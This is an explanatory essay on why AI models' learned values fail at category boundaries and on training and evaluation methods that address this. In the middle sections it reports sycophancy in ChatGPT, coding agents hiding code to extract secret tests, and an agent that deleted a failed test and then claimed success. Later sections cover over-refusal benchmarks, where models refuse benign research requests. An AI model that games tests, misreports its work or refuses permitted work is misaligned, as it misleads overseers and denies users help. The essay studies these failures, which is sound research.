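Not every kind of training causes mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that when developers train a model to imitate example answers, its output can end up less or more varied than the examples. The bias in preference data is harder to remove, because a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would learn the bias too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) adds that preference training and similar methods make a model's own writing more predictable but barely change how much it favors predictable writing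 when it judges other text. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's writing how much it will favor predictable text as a judge.

The convergence result is compatible with overoptimization. If a reward favors familiar wording and also overvalues length or agreement, training would produce long, agreeable answers in very ordinary prose.

### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

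The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Automated tests of the new model looked good, and so did trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the model based on the positive results. The user trials could not serve as an independent check because they too measured whether users liked the answers.

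This failure of a learned value is better documented than most. Users usually approve of answers that help them, but a user who wants praise for a bad plan will approve of answers that don't. The model moved towards extreme agreement, while its answers still resembled what people write to each other every day. Some answers were probably also boundary cases, which some readers would call encouragement and others flattery. The ratings recorded only whether a user was pleased, so we can't tell from them how often people would have disagreed.

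In a more harmless case, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The habit then spread to other personalities through later training data. Like the orange of the starfish, the goblins went along with the intended style, but people would easily agree that more goblins do not make an answer nerdier.

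### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Developers often reward coding agents for passing automated tests. An agent can pass by writing a correct program, but also by finding the expected answer or tampering with the tests. The AI evaluation organization METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

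The cheating made it hard to say how capable the model was. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by the hours they take a skilled human. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models new problems and blocked the ways the answers could leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest problems, by searching the project's history, then its stored data, and then the whole file system. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where the answer did leak. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying the models' training.

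*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews the year's other reports and finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though their cheating has become more sophisticated. In one study it describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to hold different beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favored what the grader rewarded, and this tendency grew during training. Turner's distinction between using grades in training and producing a system that aims at grades is still valid, but here using grades seems to have led at least partly to a system that aims at them.

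Cheating also occurs in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the conversion was complete. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report that Cawley (2026) covers in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in visible misbehavior could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

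### Bugs and misjudged values

A test suite is usually an ordinary program with exact conditions for passing. If it accepts an empty file, the cause is a bug, not the graded structure of human concepts. A programmer can fix the test without asking anyone what "honest" means, whereas fixing the reward for goblins takes more or better examples of the intended style. If well-informed people still disagree about whether an answer is supportive or flattering, neither repair is enough, and someone has to decide where to put the boundary.

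Most test-gaming is therefore weak evidence about learned values. It does show that a strong search finds gaps in a score and exploits them mainly when doing the task as intended is difficult. The robot that made a room barely tidy enough was saving effort in the same way. But the room was a borderline case of tidiness, while the agent that deleted a test clearly hadn't finished the job.

Sometimes the models appear to have the right concept. In reasoning that Rogero quotes, OpenAI models call their own plans a "hack" or a "fudge", and some agents in Zhang's coding sessions reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then did it anyway. These agents failed to act on the concept. Wentworth and Yudkowsky also treated having a concept and acting on it as separate questions.

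"Cheating" also has boundary cases. Looking through a project's history for an existing fix is good practice for a working programmer, but an agent that does it during a test defeats the test's purpose. As with the toy car in the park, whether the rule applies depends on what it is for. Such cases could affect how much cheating an evaluator counts, but they are very different from the deliberate extraction of hidden answers that METR describes.

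### What a direct test would need

None of these studies tests whether optimization favors boundary cases of a value concept. The experiments with gold models cannot test this, because a gold model gives every answer a definite score, even one that would divide people evenly. Aouad and colleagues came closest when they added noise to the gold model's choices, so that close pairs could go either way. About a third of the labels changed, but the peak quality still followed roughly the same curve. However, the noise only hid a definite score, and a real boundary case may not have one.

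A direct test would need many people to judge the same answers, and to judge them again later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters can share the same values and still understand "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" differently, and that forcing them to choose hides real uncertainty. It recommends an "unsure" option. Hampton's experiments suggest that this would not be enough, since people's use of such an option is itself unstable, so researchers should also measure disagreement directly. If a share $p$ of the judges call an answer honest, a simple measure is

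$$D = 4p(1-p)$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the judges split evenly. Researchers could train a reward model for honesty on some of these judgements, pick the best of 1, 10, 100 and more answers, and have new people judge the winners. If optimization favors boundary cases, the average $D$ should rise with $n$. If it favors sparse regions or extremes, the winners should become less like the training examples, or longer or more agreeable, while people still agree about whether they are honest.

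The test would also need a comparison with a sharply defined property, such as whether all the arithmetic in an answer is correct. The reward models for the two properties should be trained on the same amount of data and start out equally accurate. If both fail at about the same optimization pressure, the vague boundary of "honest" is probably not the cause.

Researchers should run the search twice, once for the most honest answer and once for the most persuasive sales pitch that an honesty classifier will accept. If the analysis of the sales chatbot is right, $D$ will rise mainly in the second search, because the pitches that sell best may be the ones that barely pass the classifier.

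## Training methods for cases outside the clear examples

Developers can try to fix learned values without waiting for such a test. They can keep a system close to its clear examples, gather information about the cases those examples leave open, train the system to extend the concept itself, or teach it what a rule is for. These methods fix different faults. For instance, a household robot that only produces ordinary rooms will not carry the furniture into the garden, but it must still decide what to do with the jigsaw.

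### Conservative concepts

A learner usually looks for a simple rule that fits its labeled examples, and that rule often covers far more than the examples. *Conservative concept boundary*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with numbers. If a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not, many rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it covers | Largest member |
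|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | None |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

A conservative concept covers as few cases as possible while staying simple. The list of four numbers is too narrow because a system that followed it could never produce anything new, whereas the rule about primes also allows 7 and 11. The choice of rule matters most when a system searches. A system looking for the largest member would go as high as it could count under "all odd numbers", but would stop at 19 under the other rules.

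For an ordinary classifier to do the same, its designers would have to penalize a rule for how much it covers, including cases nobody has labeled. Commenters on the essay suggested that a heavy penalty for false positives would be enough. But the rule "all odd numbers" classifies all seven answers correctly, so even an enormous penalty on labeled examples would not rule it out.

Arbital's main example is an AI system that must make a safe burrito after seeing five good burritos and five negative examples. If one negative example is a burrito with botulinum toxin, the system may learn to leave out botulinum but not ricin, and adding an example with ricin would not teach it about radioactive iodine. The designers would have to think of every poison to exclude them all this way. But none of the five good burritos contained poison, so a narrow enough concept of a good burrito excludes all poisons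 at once. The system can also stick to familiar methods. It could buy ingredients and cook them, as people do, and have a person check any unusual step, such as building the burrito with molecular machinery.

A conservative concept keeps a search out of sparse regions and away from the extreme solutions there. It does less to prevent bad choices among the options it still covers. The robot that had to stay within a fixed distance of the tidy prototype went to the limit of that distance, and Arbital acknowledges that a strong search might find something dangerous even inside a narrow concept. Narrowing a concept also moves its boundary without making it sharper. Hampton's participants were no more consistent when judging what "definitely" belonged to a category than when judging what simply belonged to it.

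The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed another way to get cautious behavior in *To me, the most natural way* (2016). The system keeps several hypotheses about what counts as a burrito and makes the thing that is most probably a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. In the number example, suppose the system assigns 50% probability to "odd numbers", 30% to "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and 20% to "primes from 3 to 19". Then 21 has a 50% chance of belonging, 9 has an 80% chance and 7 is certain to belong. The system therefore chooses 7 over 21 without being explicitly told to be conservative.

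Yudkowsky replied that the object the system rates most likely to be a burrito could still be a strange one. If the bad examples were stale, the system might remove every trace of staleness and produce something that no longer resembles food. Whether this happens depends on which hypotheses the system includes. A system with no hypothesis that sets an upper limit would group $9^{999}$ with 3 and 19 with complete confidence.

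### A limit on unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to put a number on how far a system strays from its examples. Her essay *Learning a concept using only positive examples* treats the good examples as samples from a natural distribution $b$, such as the burritos that people make. If $f$ is the distribution of burritos that the system makes, its unnaturalness in bits is

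$$u = \log_2 \max_x \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}$$

so no burrito becomes more than $2^u$ times as likely as it naturally was. For example, a machine might be able to make only one in a million of the natural burritos. If it samples from those in their natural proportions, each becomes a million times as likely, which is about 20 bits.

Let $c(x)$ be the harm that burrito $x$ does, and suppose that harm is never negative. Since $f(x)$ is at most $2^u\,b(x)$ for every burrito,

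$$E_f[c] = \sum_x f(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x 2^u\, b(x)\,c(x) = 2^u\,E_b[c]$$

With 10 bits, the expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1,024. If ordinary burritos poison one customer in 10 million, the system's burritos poison at most about one in 10,000. The designers don't need to know which poisons exist, because the limit holds for all of them.

The KL divergence gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, it was only about 0.15, even though huge errors became ten million times as common. That increase is about 23 bits of unnaturalness, so a limit of 10 bits would have ruled out the change.

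The assumption that harm is never negative is a strong one. Taylor notes that a single burrito could conceivably change the course of history, for better or worse. Suppose half of all burritos do 100 units of good and half do 100 units of harm. A system that somehow made only the harmful half would double their probability, a change of just one bit, and raise the average harm from 0 to 100.

A quantilizer applies the same idea to choosing actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks actions by score and picks at random from the top few percent of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. If it picks from the top 1%, each of those actions becomes 100 times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. For the top 10%, the factor is 10. If people tidying a living room throw out all the furniture one time in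 a million, a robot that picks from the top 1% of what people do will throw it out at most one time in 10,000.

MIRI reports that no other strategy does better under this kind of limit. Best-of-100 sampling, for example, also makes any answer at most 100 times as likely, so it has the same worst case as a quantilizer that uses the top 1%. But on average it outscores 99.0% of ordinary answers, while the quantilizer outscores 99.5%.

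### The costs of staying close

A limit on unnaturalness can leave a system unable to act. Any new way of cooking produces burritos that older methods would almost never have produced, and a harmless new spice adds as many bits of unnaturalness as an equally rare poison. Taylor sees no clear solution, because a solution would have to distinguish safe departures from unsafe ones, which was the original problem.

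Small departures also accumulate. If each burrito has one bit of unnaturalness and the system makes them independently, a batch of 100 has 100 bits, so a particular batch can be up to about $10^{30}$ times as likely as under the base distribution. For harms that simply add up, such as cases of food poisoning, the expected total at most doubles. The larger factor matters when the harm depends on the whole batch, as in Taylor's example of a message that nobody could read from one burrito but that someone could piece together from many. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

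Having the system make the most typical burrito possible may not be safer. A commenter on Taylor's essay proposed something close to this, choosing burritos that are easy to describe given some good recipes. Taylor answered that such burritos would be small, cold and crystalline. At the level of atoms, a warm burrito is one of an immense number of disordered arrangements, each extremely improbable.

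A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows the same effect. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, yet nearly every sequence the coin produces has about 60 heads. Maximizing probability can therefore also lead to an extreme solution, which sampling from the distribution avoids.

None of these limits helps with common boundary cases. A room with a jigsaw on the table incurs no penalty in bits if many people leave their rooms that way. If 1% of human sales talk is slightly misleading and that 1% sells best, a sales chatbot that picks from the top 1% will always be slightly misleading.

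### Asking what the examples meant

Another approach is to ask people for more information, which is most useful when the examples fit more than one concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells a fable about a neural network trained to detect tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without were taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect sunshine. A person who noticed that the photographs differed in both ways would ask which difference mattered.

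Many methods for choosing questions would fail to reveal that a system is learning the wrong concept. A system that treats the concept as brightness might look for the exact boundary by showing the user random pixels at medium brightness. The user sees no tanks and says no each time, so the system infers that only very bright pictures count. A picture of a tank under clouds would have been far more useful, because tanks and brightness imply different answers.

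The system has to identify the second concept before it can ask that question. Arbital suggests blocking the concept the system has already learned and checking whether the system can learn a different one from the same examples. Another suggestion is to generate new cases from the learned concept and check whether anything distinguishes them from the real examples. Random bright pictures would fail this check because they contain no tanks.

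Questions near the boundary help when people agree about where it is. Suppose rooms have a clutter score from 0 to 1,000 and everyone draws the line for "tidy" at the same score. Ten yes-or-no questions, each about the middle of the remaining range, can find that score to within one point. If people draw the line anywhere from 300 to 500, the same ten questions lead to a score in that range, but which one depends on who answered. The developer would then learn more by recording what share of people say yes at each score.

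Asking people about new cases works well where training examples are sparse, but it settles a boundary case only if the person who answers has the right to decide it. For example, a town council can decide whether toy cars are allowed in its park, while a visitor can only give an opinion.

Sometimes a little variety in training is enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, agents learn to run to the end and typically ignore a coin placed elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in the level. The agent needed only some examples in which the coin was not at the end.

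### Searching for mistakes

Developers can also look for a learned concept's errors and train on what they find, which is known as adversarial training. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried this in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes how the group tried to make GPT-Neo, a language model that continues a given text, continue stories so that no one in them got hurt. If a villain fires a gun, for example, the hero might dodge, or the gun might turn out to be empty.

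Redwood trained a classifier to recognize injuries and used it to reject violent continuations. People then searched for injuries that it missed, and Redwood added these to the classifier's training data. New failures became harder to find, but people still found them, much as Nguyen and colleagues kept finding new pictures that fooled their retrained digit classifier.

The method targets cases with few training examples. Someone who loses an arm is injured however oddly the story describes it, so a classifier that misses the injury is clearly wrong, and training on the new example corrects the mistake. But people may disagree about whether a stunned or heartbroken character counts as injured, and unless they agree on the right answer, a searcher can't show that the classifier is wrong.

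A strict classifier can also make the stories worse, because a model can avoid injuries by writing a story in which nothing happens or in which it was all a dream. Redwood wanted to measure how much quality the model would lose. The same question arises for any filter that a system can pass by doing less.

### Value generalization

All of these methods depend on people to supply the missing information or to keep the system near what they have already approved. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, wants systems that can extend a value correctly on their own, an ability he calls value generalization. His essay *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that most possible alignment failures are failures of this ability, and that nobody can divide alignment into simpler problems without it.

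Armstrong thinks values are harder to extend than other concepts. Biologists could drop the idea of a vital force once it stopped being useful, but a system that is supposed to prevent suffering can't drop "suffering" when it meets a kind of mind that nobody had considered. It would have to notice that the situation is new in a way that matters, work out which features to consider, and then decide or ask a good question. Training a model's internal similarities to match people's, as Li and colleagues did, might help it choose those features.

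Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained agents in *CoinRun* on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and tested them on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Their agent first explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared the agent's observations from these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the end and getting the coin.

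| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal that a person picked from two pictures | 71.70% |

The standard agent did barely better than random movement. In one level it ran past the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the new agent went back for the coin. That behavior is better evidence than the percentages, because only the new agent practised on the new levels, which could explain some of its lead.

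Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem. That claim seems too strong, because their best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to find out why it works. Still, a single answer from a person improved performance by about six percentage points, because the system had already narrowed the question to two possibilities.

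Averaging the two goals works well here because an agent can pursue both. It scores 0.5 for reaching the end without the coin or for taking the coin and stopping, and 1 for taking the coin and then running to the end. If the goals conflict, as with Alexander's train lines, no plan can achieve both. The experiment also covers only a sparse region, since a coin in the middle of a level is unusual for the agent but people would agree that it is a coin.

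### Partial help instead of refusal

For boundary cases, a developer can try to reduce how much depends on exactly where the line is drawn. Chatbots used to learn a line between requests to answer in full and requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which two users want the same technical details for setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the details could do the same harm in either case.

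Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model scores how helpful an answer is and another how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer can also count as helpful if it explains a refusal well or offers a safer alternative. The made-up scores in this table show how the product works for the firework request.

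| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and where to get training | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

General guidance is a reasonable answer whether the user is a technician or a criminal, so the model no longer has to infer which. But the last row has the highest reward. Whenever extra detail raises helpfulness by a larger proportion than it lowers safety, training pushes the model to give slightly more detail than it should, just as the sales chatbot drifts towards pitches that barely pass. A smooth penalty makes these violations smaller but doesn't remove the incentive for them.

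The results fit fairly well with the idea that learned values fail at category boundaries. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on the others. It was also much more helpful on malicious requests, where it could explain risks or suggest alternatives. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

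Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of that model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, the first OpenAI model to use the method, showed larger gains over o3. On questions related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the smaller controlled comparison is better evidence of the method's effect.

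Safe completion still needs a boundary. Under OpenAI's current policy, the boundary depends on whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, and people can disagree about that too. But when the model misjudges a case near the boundary, it now gives one detail too many or too few, whereas before it would have given complete instructions or refused.

### Teaching the purpose of a rule

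A model that knows what a rule is for could handle some cases that neither the wording nor the examples cover. OpenAI moved in this direction on October 29, 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in cases their instructions don't cover.

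Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Model Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed advice on style and added guidance on how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what someone wants.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new text in which OpenAI warns that a purely literal model fails in situations that the people directing it did not quite foresee. If the model may look past the wording, however, it could privately decide what a person really wants, and OpenAI warns against that too. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has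 made.

A model that follows the Spec should ask the council about Hart's toy car instead of guessing. This is sensible because the council never decided how much quiet to give up for the children.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the Spec a solid document but objects to many of its new examples because several considerations in them point to the same answer. Such examples do not teach a model how to handle the frequent conflicts among the five values. In the aphasia study that Hampton describes, only practice on atypical items carried over to the rest of a category. People with aphasia are a distant comparison for language models, but a developer could easily test whether harder examples work better for a model.

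After writing down purposes, developers still have to train models to act on them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect its revised Model Spec, and that the company is exploring new training methods to build the principles into its models' behavior (*OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

One existing method trains models on written policies. For safe completions, Yuan and colleagues gave a model the relevant policy, had it reason about the policy before answering, and kept the reasoning and answer if a second model judged the answer safe. They then trained on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model had to learn to recall and apply it. But o3 had learned to reason about policies in much the same way, so comparing it with GPT-5 does not show what such reasoning adds. A policy can also be a list of what to allow and forbid,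 with little explanation of why.

To find out whether reasons help, researchers could train two models on the same rules and verdicts but explain each rule's purpose to only one. They should then test both models on cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, such as Fuller's army truck on its pedestal. They would have to check what the models do as well as what they say, because some coding agents reasoned correctly that they shouldn't disable a test and then disabled it.

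## Testing models on boundary cases

A model's average accuracy is a poor measure of whether any of these methods works. If 2% of test items lie near a concept's boundary, a model can get half of them wrong and still score 99%.

Searching for the best answer makes the problem worse. Suppose a model trained to label answers as excellent or not is right about 99% of the excellent answers and 99% of the others. If 50 of 10,000 answers are excellent, the model labels nearly all of them as excellent, along with about 100 of the other 9,950. A system that picks from the answers labeled excellent will pick one that isn't excellent about two times in three. If only 5 of the 10,000 are excellent, it will do so about 95% of the time, even though the model is just as accurate.

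In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether 8,559 chatbot responses were refusals. Its labels matched the final labels for 95.8% of the responses. But people checked only 1,413 responses, mostly apparent edge cases or ones on which the automatic judges disagreed, and overruled the model on 26.1% of them. The 95.8% figure is consistent with counting every unchecked label as correct. Many of the errors involved mixed responses, such as a refusal followed by usable help.

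### Pairs that differ in one detail

A minimal pair is two items that differ in a single detail. "How do I pick the lock on my own shed?" and "How do I pick the lock on my neighbor's shed?" differ only in who owns the shed. A model that answers only the first is responding to that difference, while one that answers both or refuses both has missed it.

Several tests of over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, use this idea. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts built on the same templates. A developer needs both sets to see whether a model has become better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones or just refuses less often. After extra training, one model that *PsychoSafe* tested refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts, fewer than the original model did, but its refusal rate on the unsafe prompts also fell,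 from 59.0% to 17.0%.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) extended the pairs to triples, with 47 sets of three requests for help with protein research. The task stays the same within a set, but the protein comes from the human body (benign), from a dangerous microbe (borderline), or from a microbe or toxin under the strictest controls (dual-use, meaning useful for both research and harm). The researchers put each request to 19 models five times in May 2026. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

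| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Difference between dual-use and benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 points |

The last column measures how well a model separates the levels. Kimi refused the most and Llama the least, but neither distinguished much between the levels. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6, and nearly all of the increase came from benign requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request.

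The results describe whole services, including any filters around the model. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same kind of reason, which suggests a general filter more than case-by-case judgement. Weidener and colleagues assigned the levels from official classifications of microbes and toxins, without asking experts whether a model should help with each request. The borderline column therefore shows where each model draws the line, but not whether the line is in the right place. Even the dual-use requests describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them isn't clearly correct. A separate set of 15 requests with openly harmful aims was easier to score. Seven models refused these every time, while three refused only once in 75 attempts.

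A developer may also block borderline requests on purpose. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, knowing that they would block some benign or borderline uses. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates on benign requests of any recent model. A model can have a low refusal rate on benign requests in general and still refuse many requests near the boundary, so developers should report the two rates separately.

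### Caution and discrimination

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found practically no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones. It covered 21 open models, most of them fairly old. On one set of prompts, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5, at a similar size, did better on both, with rates of 0.8% and 0.2%. But *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84).

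The two studies used different models and prompts, so both results could be right. If models differ mainly in how cautious they are, those that refuse more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones. If they differ mainly in how well they tell the two apart, the better models will refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. A mixture of these differences can produce a correlation near zero between the two refusal rates.

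### Changes that should not matter

A model can also change its answer because of a morally irrelevant detail. Thomas and colleagues made small edits to 200 moral scenarios. Half of the edits changed the correct verdict and half did not. They tested four models from 2025 with ten kinds of prompt. Even with the most robust prompts, accuracy was usually 2 to 5 percentage points lower on the edited scenarios than on the originals.

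Much larger effects are possible. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option came first. The safety filter returned no reason, so the cause is unknown. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options, so it shows each pair of moral violations in both orders.

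### Conflicts between written rules

Writing minimal pairs requires knowing which answer is right. A written specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec can leave that open in some cases, and its writers may not notice which ones. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of searching for such cases. The team included researchers from the AI companies Anthropic and Thinking Machines.

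Researchers started from a list of about 3,300 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also asked for two versions of each request in which the user clearly leaned toward one of the values. In one example, a user has half an hour before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 requests.

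Twelve models answered the requests, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each value. For each request, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for each value and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If half the models score 2 and half score 5 on that value, the disagreement is 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

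Models from different companies could disagree because their developers want different things, so the researchers looked separately at five OpenAI models that all had to follow the same Model Spec. Three models, including one of those five, judged whether the answers complied. None of the five models' answers complied for 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least, compared with 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so when none does, the rules may conflict. For example, under the Model Spec, models had to assume that users have good intentions but also avoid giving risky information, and for some requests any answer broke one of these rules.

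Models can disagree even when the rules do not conflict. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges found every answer compliant, so the Model Spec gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

Searching for disagreement between models also misses problems that all the models share. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec said that no topic was off limits and gave a similar example in which the model should help.

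The three judges often disagreed too. Each pair gave the same verdict on about 70% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One disputed answer was a science curriculum for homeschooled children that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. One judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another thought the omissions made it inaccurate. The researchers checked such disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, not from carelessness. The results are good evidence that the rules were unclearly worded, but they do not show how often people would disagree about the same answers.

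### Verdicts and moral competence

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, argues that most tests of moral judgement measure the wrong thing. It surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test language models. All but one asked for verdicts on cases, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Nearly all the papers described each case in a few sentences that already contained the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

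The shed question has this problem, since it contains little besides a lock and an owner. An agent that manages someone's repairs might learn who owns the shed only from one line in a long email chain, and would have to realize that the line matters. A model could pass every minimal pair and still miss that line. But a model that fails the short version is unlikely to do better when the same fact is buried in emails, so minimal pairs are still useful for finding failures.

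Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that most moral questions have a single correct answer. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. The reasons should be the ones that led to the verdict, but none of the 69 papers tested whether they were.

The proposal to accept a range of answers does not remove the boundary problem, because someone has to decide where the range ends. Still, people who disagree about the best answer may find it easier to agree that some answers are unacceptable.

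### Conflict, disagreement and missing information

Only three of the surveyed papers tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. This ability is central to Edge Alignment, an approach proposed in the position paper *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that developers look for three signs that an ordinary one-shot answer is the wrong response.

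| Sign | How to detect it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Goals conflict | Separate scores for each goal rank the answers differently | Apply firm limits first, then show the trade-off |
| People affected disagree | Different groups prefer different answers | Represent the different views, or refer the decision to someone with authority |
| Information is missing | The right answer depends on a fact the user hasn't given | Ask, or decline to give a definite answer |

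Only the second sign matches the definition of a boundary case as one on which competent judges disagree, though they often disagree because goals conflict. Missing information is different because supplying it can settle the question. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants an email announcing when a product will "go live", but the schedule has separate dates for the end of testing, technical access and the public launch, so the user only has to say which date they mean.

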